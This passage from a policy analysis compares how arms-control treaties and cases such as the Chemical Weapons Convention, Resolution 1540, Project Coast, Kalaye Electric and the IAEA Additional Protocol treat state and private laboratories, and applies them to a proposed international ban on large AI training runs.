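Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is more exact. Its text, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires three things of each state:

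- It must forbid people and companies on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, to do anything that the treaty forbids to states, and must make this a crime.
- It must "not permit" such activity in any place under its control.
- It must extend its criminal law to its own citizens abroad.

The convention bans the same activities for states and companies, so a state cannot reserve for itself an activity that it must forbid to companies. A state must also report its laws and administrative measures to the inspecting body, the OPCW (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons). Other parties can therefore at least see whether the state has formally banned these activities for companies.

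The rule on citizens abroad covers natural persons, not companies. An AI treaty with the same wording would let a state prosecute an engineer who worked on a forbidden run overseas, but would not oblige it to prosecute the foreign branch of the engineer's employer. Acting against the company would be left to the country where the computers were located. If that country had not joined the ban, no state would have a clear duty to act. This gap would matter more for AI than for a chemical plant because companies often rent chips in other countries.

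The meaning of "not permit" is also open to dispute, because a government might argue that it cannot permit something it does not know about. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues uses the same phrase in its ban on training, so the argument could arise there too.

A national law may not bind the government that enacts it, even when the treaty does. Canada dealt with this in its statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Section 5 is headed "Binding on Her Majesty", and in Canadian law "Her Majesty" meant the government as a legal body. A similar section in an AI statute would remove doubt about whether a phrase such as "no person or entity" includes the government.

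The Outer Space Treaty goes further on private activity. Article VI, as given in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or non-governmental bodies carry them out. Private operators also need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. This clause was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies.

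Lawyers dispute how far Article VI changes the ordinary rules. On a broad reading, a private operator's breach is automatically a breach by its state, however careful the state's officials were. On a narrower reading, the state is responsible only if it licensed or supervised the operator poorly. An AI treaty that adopted the broad reading would make a state almost as responsible for a company's forbidden training run as for its army's. The state would have strong reason to license every large cluster and monitor it continuously, because it could not defend itself by showing that it had tried to prevent the breach.

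A rule that holds states responsible for their companies' violations would be harsh on a state whose companies hid their work well. The parties would also have to decide which state is responsible when a single run involves, for example, an American company, chips in Malaysia and customers in France. The term "national activities" does not settle this. The state hosting the chips is the practical choice, since its officials can switch them off.

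Europe's 1957 treaty on nuclear energy, the Euratom Treaty, places duties directly on the bodies that do the work. Its definition of an "undertaking", in EUR-Lex's *Article 196* (2016), covers any undertaking or institution active in the relevant field in a member state, "whatever its public or private legal status". A company and a ministry's research centre both fit, so state ownership does not exclude a laboratory from the definition. The treaty's separate limits on defence matters still apply.

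An AI treaty could copy the definition in one sentence. Copying the direct duties would be harder, because Euratom relies on the European Commission's power to inspect and penalise operators inside member states. The United States and China have never given an outside body comparable power over their companies.

A similar proposal for biological laboratories came before the Ad Hoc Group that worked on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have made states declare listed facilities "regardless of the form of their ownership or control". States never adopted the protocol, but the wording would suit an AI register, where officials could otherwise spend months arguing about whether a joint venture was public or private.

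### A rule for non-state actors only

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every state to outlaw the making, possession and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors. States must also refrain from supporting such actors, and must control the related materials, equipment and technology within their borders and in trade. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which, as Chatham House explains, allowed it to make binding rules. A state therefore could not avoid these duties by staying out of the weapons treaties.

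The Council was responding to the fear that terrorists and traffickers would obtain such weapons. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes the resolution as an attempt to fill gaps in existing law. The resolution left the weapons of states to the older treaties, and paragraph 5 preserves the rights and duties in those treaties. All five permanent members of the Council had nuclear weapons, and the resolution did not require them to give any up.

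The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Neither a private contractor that builds warheads for its government nor the ministry that employs it meets this definition. Because the definition depends on authorisation, a company can cease to be a non-state actor for a particular activity when an official signs a contract authorising it.

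The word "lawful" could restrict this. If it refers to international law, a government that has renounced biological weapons cannot lawfully authorise a company to make them. If it refers to national law, the government can create the legal authority itself. This doubt does not arise for nuclear weapons in the five recognised nuclear states, since no treaty forbids those states to possess them.

An AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would bind all UN members without years of ratification. It would need the agreement of nine of the Security Council's fifteen members, with no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. But those five governments would have little reason to let it cover their own laboratories. Resolution 1540 works alongside treaties that restrict states, and AI has no such treaty. An AI resolution would therefore make it a crime everywhere for a company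 to train a superintelligence on its own account, but would leave a defence ministry free to employ the same engineers to do it.

### Contractors and companies with defence work

A contractor-operated laboratory can fall under several of the attribution rules at once. If the US Energy Department ordered a forbidden run at Los Alamos, Article 8 would make the run an act of the United States, even though Triad, the contractor, is a separate legal entity. If no official had ordered the run, the department's power over budgets and security would be weaker evidence for attributing it to the United States.

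Suppose instead that a Triad scientist started the run at night without permission. Article 7 makes a state responsible for its organs and for bodies with governmental authority even when they disobey instructions, but it does not cover people whom the state merely directs. Lawyers could argue that designing nuclear weapons is an exercise of governmental authority. That would be harder to argue if the run were for a model of new alloys, even on the same machine.

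A state's control over a place is much easier to prove than its control over an act. Since Los Alamos is government property, a clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention would forbid the United States to permit a banned training run there. The other parties would not have to establish whose employee started it. For laboratories on government property, a treaty should probably rely on control of the place and keep attribution as a secondary argument.

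An AI company with a defence contract usually owns its buildings, so its link to the state is the money and instructions it receives. A ministry directs a model's training if it orders a new model of a given size, but not if it buys access to a finished one. In an intermediate case, the ministry might pay for better results on satellite images and leave the method to the company, which then decides by itself to exceed the limit.

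In general, a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions is not responsible if the contractor carries them out unlawfully. The state may still be responsible if the unlawful conduct was incidental to the job. Suppose the Pentagon asked for further training with no more than 10^23 FLOP, and the company used three times as much to finish on time. The extra training looks incidental to the job. If the company instead used the contract as cover to train its next commercial product, it would clearly be acting for itself.

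A treaty could avoid some of these disputes by treating any laboratory with state funding as a government laboratory. That definition would cover a company working on a secret grant, but also most university departments and nearly every large AI developer. Covering so many laboratories would do little harm if government laboratories only had extra duties. But if they had an exemption or lighter inspections, a company could escape much of the ban by taking a small defence contract.

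### A company nationalised during a ban

Suppose a company starts a forbidden run in March and its government nationalises the company in April. Responsibility for the run then depends on what the government does with the company. If officials take over the company to switch off the chips, they are carrying out their duty to prevent forbidden runs. If they make it a department of a ministry and let the run continue, every further day of the run is the act of a state organ under Article 4.

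The government might buy the laboratory's shares and leave the company in existence. It would then own the laboratory as China owns China Telecom, and ownership alone would not make the training run an act of the state. But a government that buys an AI company in the middle of a crisis usually cares about the company's work. If it instructed the laboratory to finish the model, that would satisfy Article 8, and there would probably be a record of the instructions.

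The March part of the run is harder to attribute to the state. Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for earlier private conduct if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. In 1956 an arbitral tribunal held Greece liable for a breach of a lighthouse concession that Crete had begun while it was an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire, because Greece had endorsed the breach and continued it after acquiring the island. A government that finished the run and used the model would risk a similar finding. Praising the company's engineers would not be enough, because verbal approval alone does not amount to adoption.

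Nationalisation would have much larger effects under a rule that applied only to private bodies. An AI version of Resolution 1540 would stop covering a company once it acted under the state's authority. A national law written for "companies" might also stop covering it if the government made it part of a ministry. In either case, the staff, chips and half-trained model could stay where they were. A ban that defines the laboratory by its activity would still apply after a change of owner, and drafters could add that no sale or seizure releases a site from an existing duty.

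### Project Coast's front companies

South Africa's apartheid government used companies to hide military research under Project Coast, its chemical and biological warfare programme in the 1980s and early 1990s. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories worked on toxins and dangerous microbes, and Delta G Scientific made drugs and other chemicals. Both were front companies. Their main client was the defence force, and in the earlier years they received secret money from the military medical service's budget. The main public account is the *Special Investigation into Project Coast* by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid.

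A committee of senior officers supervised the programme. It included the chief of the defence force, the heads of finance and intelligence, the surgeon general and the project officer, Wouter Basson. Once the companies were running, the committee met only to approve the annual budget and in emergencies. One of the companies, Delta G, belonged to a holding company, Medchem Consolidated Investments. In 1992 Delta G made about 1,000 kilograms of ecstasy, which another Medchem subsidiary probably put into capsules. Witnesses described the drug work as research on crowd control.

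The head researcher on military projects at Roodeplaat kept what became known as the sales list. It included anthrax in cigarettes and botulinum, a nerve toxin, in milk. He stated in an affidavit that he wrote the list when Basson asked him to supply toxins to a group of people. The surgeon general conceded at the hearing that such a list could not be part of a legitimate defensive programme.

South Africa had been a party to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975. The companies' separate legal form would have been no defence for work that the officers ordered, because Article 8 attributes such work to the state. International law also allows a court to disregard a company's separate legal form if the company is merely a device for evasion. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission could not tell whether Basson's superiors had lost control or were complicit. This may not matter for attribution,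 because under Article 7 the acts of a military officer in his official capacity count as the state's even if he exceeds his orders. Basson's personal guilt is a separate matter, and a South African court acquitted him of all criminal charges in 2002.

Outsiders at the time would have found it hard to classify the companies as government or private. An ownership register would have listed them as private. Their funding would have revealed the state's role, but only to someone who could trace secret payments through the military medical budget. A rule based on activity would have covered Roodeplaat whoever owned it, although an inspector would still have needed a reason to visit. The Soviet Union similarly hid its biological weapons programme within Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

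Even the state's own investigators struggled to establish the facts. In 1996 the surgeon general and an intelligence official told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the programme had been defensive and no longer existed. Police then arrested Basson in January 1997 and seized four trunks of documents, which gave the investigators proof that this account was incomplete. They had only about four months for the detailed inquiry and never established what had happened to 1,000 kilograms of methaqualone, a sedative. Shortly before the public hearing, the new democratic government asked the commission to hold it in private, partly because publicity might breach South Africa's duty not to spread weapons knowledge. The commissioners refused, but let a government lawyer attend to guard against leaks. An inquiry into a secret AI laboratory could face the same objection, because the training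 methods it uncovered might help others to break the ban.

Once a government sells a front company and stops directing it, the company's new work no longer counts as the state's. The same scientists may still have their notes and cultures, or in the case of AI a copy of the model, and the state still has a duty to prevent their use. *Project Coast*, a UN book on the programme, has a chapter on allegations of fraud in the sale of Delta G and Roodeplaat. In recommendations hosted by the broadcaster SABC, the commission called for an investigation into whether directors of the linked companies had taken part in fraud with state funds, and for the dismantling of anything left of the programme.

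### Kalaye Electric

According to Iran Watch's *Kalaye Electric*, an Iranian opposition group publicly named the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran on 20 February 2003. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then asked to visit. Iran described the workshop as a watch factory that also made a few parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

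The dispute over Kalaye was about what had happened in the workshop, and Iran did not argue that it was a private business outside its control. The IAEA (2003) reported in June that Iran admitted to making centrifuge components there, but denied using nuclear material at Kalaye or anywhere else in its centrifuge programme, claiming that it had tested the design with simulations. Under the safeguards agreement then in force, Iran had to declare nuclear material and the facilities that used it. It did not have to declare a workshop that only made parts, so its claim to have used no uranium there mattered far more than who owned the company.

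Iran delayed the inspectors for months. By the time they took samples in August, the site had undergone "considerable modification" since their first visit in March, according to an IAEA report quoted by the Arms Control Association. On 16 September, the IAEA told Iranian officials that the samples still contained particles of high and low enriched uranium. Iran then acknowledged that it had secretly assembled and tested centrifuges at Kalaye from 1997 to 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*. It blamed the traces on contaminated parts from abroad. This might explain some of the particles, but in October Iran also admitted to small tests with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002, which it should have declared.

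Because the rule covered an activity, Iran could not avoid it by acting through a company, but it could still argue that the activity it declared fell just short of the one covered. The owner of an AI cluster could similarly claim that its chips only ran existing models. Uranium particles survived months of building work in Iran, but a training run leaves no comparable residue on a chip. An inspector who arrived six months late might have only electricity records and whatever logs the operator had kept.

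Iran's centrifuge programme used several kinds of site besides Kalaye. In January 2004 the IAEA gained access to military workshops that had helped to make centrifuge components (IAEA 2004). The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that June that Iran had also told the agency that a private company had made a few parts for a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2. If Iran's duties had depended on who owned each workshop, inspectors would have needed separate legal grounds to investigate the military workshops and the private company.

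## Nuclear treaties: safeguards, military exemptions and the declaration of research

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over the most dangerous nuclear work from governments and companies. The Soviet Union refused, and later treaties left nuclear work to governments and companies. In most countries inspectors now check uranium and plutonium whoever holds them. But the treaties make large allowances for submarine fuel and for the weapons programmes of five states, and they have separate rules for research.

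### An international owner

The American proposal grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Five consultants wrote it for the State Department, including executives from Monsanto and General Electric, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. They argued that inspection alone would fail as long as "nations or their citizens" could lawfully run plants that made bomb material. An inspector at a plutonium reactor would have to work out what the owner meant to do with the product. If only an international authority could run such reactors, anyone else who started building one would be breaking the rules, and nobody would have to prove a military purpose.

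The consultants sorted nuclear work by danger. The authority would mine uranium and thorium, enrich uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments, universities and companies could use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and generate power from denatured fuel, which contains additives that make it hard to use in a bomb. The authority would license these reactors, usually by dealing with the national government even when a private body ran the site. The consultants expected the authority's own plants to produce about half of all nuclear power.

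Barnard and colleagues wanted the authority to study bombs because a body that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. They also expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as the science changed, and wanted the authority to keep reviewing it. An AI agency that set limits on training would need technical knowledge for the same reasons. Miotti's 2023 treaty text gives its proposed agency a similar research role.

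The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the authority's monopoly on explosives research but accepted "managerial control or ownership" of other dangerous work, so an owner might keep a plant but lose control of its operations. Baruch added punishments for violations and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

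Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, starting with an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as the American ambassador Smith (1946) reported in a telegram. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and industry to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union also refused to give up the veto.

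Perhaps neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement enough to solve this problem. Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable, according to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction to the Soviet documents. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a blog post that quotes a historical study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, describes how support for such radical schemes can be "tenuous and cynical". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952.

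The single international AI laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023 would also depend on the order of events, because a country whose companies led the field would have to stop them while the laboratory was new and rivals' secret projects were hard to rule out. Common ownership of the laboratory would make violations easier to recognise later but would not protect countries during the handover.

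### Material in non-nuclear-weapon states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the checks by which the IAEA verifies that nuclear material does not go into weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

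The standard terms for those checks are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually known as INFCIRC/153. In paragraph 1, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to make sure those safeguards are applied.

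Neither paragraph mentions ownership. A company's fuel plant in Germany and a state institute's reactor in South Korea both have to account for their uranium, and each country's government answers to the IAEA for its facility. The model agreement also requires each government to keep its own accounts of nuclear material, which inspectors check by independent measurement. A government therefore cannot excuse itself by saying it never asked a private laboratory what nuclear material was there.

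Small quantities can be exempt, again without regard to the owner. At a state's request, the IAEA must exempt plutonium and enriched uranium up to a total of one kilogram for the whole country. If ten laboratories each held 200 grams of plutonium, only five could have it exempted. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, so five kilograms at 20 per cent would use up the allowance. By contrast, Scher and colleagues' AI draft applies its lower limit of 10^22 FLOP to each training run, so a government could let many laboratories work just below it.

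South Korea's case shows why material in a government laboratory needs the same checks. In 2004 the government told the IAEA that scientists at the state-run Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without declaring it. They had produced about 0.2 grams, some of it enriched to 77 per cent. The government said a few scientists had carried out the experiment without its knowledge. The IAEA's governing board expressed serious concern but did not send the case to the Security Council. South Korea disclosed the experiments while preparing its first declarations under the Additional Protocol, a newer agreement that extends to research.

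### Submarines and paragraph 14

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear explosives, but not from using nuclear engines in their navies. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 therefore lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows.

A state that wants to suspend safeguards on nuclear material for a military use must first tell the IAEA. It must make clear that the use will not break any earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that nobody will use the material in a weapon while safeguards are suspended. The two sides then agree, as far as possible, on how long the suspension will last or the circumstances in which it will apply. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful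 work.

The IAEA's consent covers only timing, reporting and similar procedures, and does not involve approving the military activity or having classified knowledge of it. Inspectors may therefore know that a navy has a certain weight of uranium without being able to check where it is. The exemption depends on use, so a private shipyard could be covered when working for the navy, but a company could not claim the exemption for a commercial reactor.

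No country has yet completed this procedure. Canada considered buying nuclear-powered submarines in the late 1980s but abandoned the idea. Under the 2021 AUKUS partnership, Australia plans to obtain such submarines from the United States and later build its own with Britain. American and British naval reactors use highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme, and the partners say it will receive the fuel in sealed, welded reactor units. China objects to any transfer of weapons-grade material to a non-nuclear-weapon state and disputes that paragraph 14 was meant to cover such transfers.

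Brazil's navy is developing its own reactor and enriches uranium at its Aramar centre near São Paulo. Inspectors visit the enrichment plants there even though the navy runs them. Brazil's safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina and a joint inspection agency, has its own clause on submarines, Article 13, which calls for "special procedures" while nuclear material is in use for propulsion.

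Both countries were negotiating arrangements with the IAEA in 2025, but neither had concluded one by that autumn. In November 2025 the United States announced its support for South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, so the first arrangement could become a precedent for others. The main dispute is over when the exempt use begins. A narrow reading would suspend safeguards only while the fuel is in the submarine. A broader reading could also suspend them while the fuel is being made, transported or stored, when it would be easier to divert.

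An AI treaty could similarly let an army withdraw some of its chips from monitoring if it reported how many it had taken and when they would return. That would be riskier than the submarine clause. A navy would have to open a sealed reactor to remove its fuel, and the missing uranium would show up when the fuel came back, but an army could train a forbidden model on the withdrawn chips and return them in perfect working order.

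### Voluntary offers by nuclear-weapon states

During the negotiations for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to rules that would send inspectors only to states without nuclear weapons. The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation traces the American safeguards agreement to this dispute. The objectors feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while American competitors escaped both. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites to inspection, except those with direct significance for national security. The resulting agreement took effect on 9 December 1980, and the other four nuclear-weapon states made their own offers.

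Under a voluntary offer, the state lists the sites that inspectors may visit, and the IAEA chooses among them. The United States has listed many civilian plants, but the IAEA has usually inspected only a few because its funds are limited and the United States already has nuclear weapons. The United States can also remove a site from the list. The UK government (2018) signed a new agreement of this type as Britain prepared to leave Euratom.

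The kind of laboratory matters much more in the five nuclear-weapon states than elsewhere. A German company and a German state institute have the same basic duties for their uranium. In the United States, a commercial fuel plant may be open to inspection while the weapons work at Los Alamos is not. The US offer of inspections satisfied some of industry's complaints, but it did not verify limits on American weapons, because the treaty set none.

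### Research without uranium

INFCIRC/153 deals mainly with nuclear material, so it barely covers a workshop that designs centrifuges without using uranium. Iran relied on this gap when it described the Kalaye Electric workshop as a maker of parts. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA's members agreed on a stronger text, the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997). These rules bind a state only after it concludes its own Additional Protocol. More than 140 states had one in force by 2025, but Brazil did not.

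The protocol defines nuclear research by its subject. It covers work to develop a process or system in any of seven areas: conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (small assemblies for testing chain reactions), reprocessing, and the treatment of certain radioactive waste. Basic and theoretical science fall outside it, as do medical and agricultural applications. A state must then work out whether it has a connection with the research, because the duty differs:

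| | Research connected with the state: Article 2.a(i) | Other research: Article 2.b(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The state funds, specifically authorises or controls the work, or someone does it on the state's behalf | None of these |
| Subjects | All seven areas | Enrichment, reprocessing, and treatment of waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 |
| Place | Anywhere, including abroad | Anywhere in the state's own territory |
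| Duty | Provide a general description and the location | "Make every reasonable effort" to provide the same details |
| Timing | Within 180 days, then yearly updates by 15 May | The same |

A state's duties are therefore stricter for its own research than for private research. Article 2.a(x) widens this difference by requiring a state to report its approved ten-year plans for its nuclear fuel cycle, including planned research. Negotiators dropped an earlier proposal to include private companies' plans.

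The test of state involvement covers most contractor-operated laboratories. A company that runs a site for a ministry usually works on the ministry's behalf and with its money, so its separate legal status does not matter. At the talks, the chairman agreed with Britain that Article 2.a(i) included all research with any link to the state. However, an early draft also covered research "owned" by the state, and the final text omits that word. Whether the article covers a state-owned company that pays for its own research therefore depends on whether the state controls the work.

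Suppose the science ministry of a non-nuclear-weapon state gives a university a grant to design a better centrifuge, and the researchers test its rotors without uranium. Article 2.a(i) applies because the ministry funds the work and it concerns enrichment. The government must tell the IAEA where the laboratory is and describe the project in general terms, even if the university objects or the researchers run their tests in another country. The same duty would apply to work in a defence ministry's laboratory. If the university team studied only the basic physics of rotating gases, the government would not have to declare it under this article.

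Suppose a company spends its own money on a laser system for enriching uranium and tests it on a harmless substitute for uranium. The state has given it no grant, contract or specific permission. Article 2.b(i) applies, so the government must make every reasonable effort to find out about the work and report it. It might survey companies, ask this one for details or pass a law that requires an answer. If the company refuses and the government has tried every reasonable means, the government may have met its obligation even though it didn't provide the information.

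Small changes to the company's project would change what must be reported. If the company were designing a new reactor with its own money, neither research clause would require a report. If it accepted a government grant for that reactor, Article 2.a(i) would cover the project. If it ran a test with uranium, ordinary safeguards would apply. If it began manufacturing laser enrichment equipment, the state would have to report the scale of its operations under Article 2.a(iv), whoever owned the factory. That article also covers the assembly of gas centrifuges, so the absence of uranium would no longer be grounds for leaving a workshop such as Kalaye Electric undeclared.

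### Why private research got a weaker rule

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) explains how the two clauses came about. The first draft of the protocol did not separate public from private research. It asked states to describe all nuclear research that did not involve nuclear material, "to the extent known" to them.

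Germany objected in December 1995 that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for such research. Most of these bodies did not have to register the research or obtain a licence, so the government might not know about it. The IAEA's staff then proposed that states have a firm duty to report sensitive research by anyone, and a wider range of research if the state owned, funded or authorised it. Japan replied that governments could not usually obtain this information from companies or guarantee that it was correct. Egypt and Slovakia wanted the protocol to exclude all research that did not involve nuclear material.

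Germany and Belgium initially wanted the duty to report to depend on national law, but the IAEA's staff warned that this would let a state make the protocol meaningless by passing its own laws. Other governments worried about searches of private property and about individual rights. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the negotiators had to choose between a much weaker protocol and a large expansion of state control over private business.

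Germany proposed moving private research into a separate article with a softer duty. The United States and most other speakers opposed the proposal in October 1996, but the chairman adopted it in his next draft and nobody objected the following January. Mexico warned that the softer wording, "every reasonable effort", was vague and might create loopholes. Britain and the chairman answered that it imposed a serious obligation. The negotiators also rejected a general exception for national constitutions, so the softer wording still requires states to act.

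Private enrichment research got a weaker rule than public research because governments knew less about it and had less power over it. Nobody in this account argued that it was less dangerous. Under an AI moratorium, limited knowledge and power would be a much weaker reason for treating large private data centres the same way, since they are hard to hide and a government can require owners to register them before any training begins. The reason is stronger for a small private group working on training methods with a few rented chips. The nuclear rule would therefore be a better model for declaring AI research than for declaring AI hardware.

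### What inspectors may do at a research site

Access rights differ less than reporting duties. Under Article 5.b of the IAEA text, a state must let inspectors visit both kinds of declared research site. If it cannot, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, without delay. This qualification applies to both a ministry's laboratory and a company's, although a government would find it harder to explain why it could not give inspectors access to its own laboratory.

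Inspectors cannot visit these sites routinely. They may go to settle a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it, and the state normally gets a chance to explain first. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' written notice with its reasons. At the site, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, and examine production and shipping records that matter to safeguards.

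Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see, to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build weapons. These limits may not prevent inspectors from gaining credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The article does not list military secrecy as a separate ground, so an army laboratory in a non-nuclear-weapon state has no general right to keep inspectors out.

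These powers work better for finding uranium than for finding a forbidden training run, which leaves no particles to sample. The protocol does not give inspectors a general right to read a laboratory's research files. An AI treaty that copied the protocol's list of permitted activities would let inspectors see the machines but learn very little.

### The American national security exclusion

Under the model protocol's foreword, states with full safeguards have to accept every measure in the text, while nuclear-weapon states may choose the measures they think would help prevent the spread of weapons.

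The United States accepted the whole Model Additional Protocol but added an exclusion. Under Article 1.b of its own protocol, in force since 6 January 2009, it applies the model's measures except where they would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to places or information connected with them. Article 1.c also allows the United States to use managed access for such activities. The American government decides which activities have direct significance, and the protocol gives the IAEA no way to overrule it.

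The exclusion can remove a site from the declaration as well as from inspection, because it also protects information. A foreign state might never learn that the laboratory had an excluded project. Suppose the Energy Department funded two enrichment projects, one for commercial fuel and one for naval reactors. The first would normally appear in the declaration under Article 2.a(i). The government could withhold the second if it judged that disclosure would reveal national security work. The exclusion would also cover a private contractor on the naval project, because it protects activities regardless of ownership.

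The UK government's protocol text takes a narrower approach, covering state-linked research only if it is for a non-nuclear-weapon state, in co-operation with one or "otherwise relevant to" one. Britain therefore does not have to claim a security exclusion to keep purely domestic weapons research undeclared. The British and American rules both fit a treaty meant to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In an AI moratorium intended to restrain every party, an exclusion like the American one would exempt the laboratories that rivals most wanted to check.

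### Iran's research limits

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, restricted research by limiting which machines Iran's scientists could build and where they could test them. The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, in force since 1974, had applied safeguards only to nuclear material.

For ten years, Iran could use uranium to test only four types of advanced centrifuge, the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, and only without accumulating enriched uranium. It could not pursue laser enrichment or any other method of separating uranium isotopes during that time. For 15 years, it could do no enrichment research at its underground Fordow site, and no research on reprocessing spent fuel or on uranium and plutonium metal. Annex I also restricted mechanical tests, in which centrifuges spin without uranium,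 to the Natanz pilot plant and the Tehran Research Centre.

These limits applied to Iran as a state, whether its scientists worked for the atomic energy organisation, a university, the defence ministry or a private company. Restricting centrifuge tests to two sites also made violations easier to recognise. A test anywhere else broke the agreement, and inspectors did not have to establish who owned the building or what the test was for. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had hoped for a similar advantage from an international monopoly, but the agreement with Iran achieved it while leaving both permitted sites in Iranian ownership.

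Section T of Annex I to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal covered research that could help design a bomb, and it had no expiry date. Iran agreed not to develop or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. It also needed approval from a joint commission of the deal's parties before using certain detonation systems or high-speed cameras for non-nuclear purposes. A university that wanted such a camera for ordinary explosives research would have needed the same approval as an army laboratory.

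Section T's ban on computer models is the closest nuclear parallel to a ban on AI research, and it was hard to verify. Iran did not have to declare specific sites or software under the section. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters in September 2017 that his inspectors had limited tools for verifying it, and Russia disputed whether the IAEA had any role in the section. Iran's promise covered every institution, but outsiders had no regular way to find out whether a military laboratory was keeping it.

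The limits did not last. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. In September 2019 Iran announced that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge research, and in February 2021 inspectors confirmed that it had produced a small amount of uranium metal. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month, after following it provisionally since 2016. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended co-operation with the IAEA, and inspectors had not returned to the bombed enrichment plants by the end of the year.

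Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement to restore earlier UN sanctions in September 2025. The restored measures include Resolution 1737 of 2006, which requires Iran to suspend all work on enrichment and reprocessing, "including research and development". Iran, Russia and China reject the restoration, and in October 2025 Iran declared that it was no longer bound by the 2015 restrictions. The ten-year research limits would have expired on 16 January 2026 anyway, and the 15-year limits in January 2031. In 2026 the Western powers therefore maintain that Iran may not do enrichment research in any laboratory, while Iran recognises no special limit on it.

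## Chemical weapons: licensed laboratories and the inspection of company sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids chemical weapons to all its parties, with no exception like the one for the five nuclear-weapon states. It still permits work with small quantities of the deadliest agents at a few kinds of site. Armies use nerve agents to test gas masks and detectors, doctors have treated cancer with a nitrogen mustard, and laboratories use the shellfish poison saxitoxin in medical diagnosis. Inspectors from the OPCW, the convention's inspecting body, visit the larger of the permitted sites, as well as chemical companies that have never made a weapon.

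### The one-tonne ceiling

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have few other uses. It includes sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin. Part VI of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the rules for these chemicals. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that an annex has the same legal force as the articles.

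A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against toxic chemicals, in amounts it can justify for those purposes. One tonne is very little compared with a Cold War arsenal, since the United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the convention. But one tonne could still kill a great many people, so Part VI also limits where anyone may make them.

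| Kind of site | Permitted purposes | Limit on production | Must the state approve it? | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | The national ceiling of one tonne | Yes | Yes |
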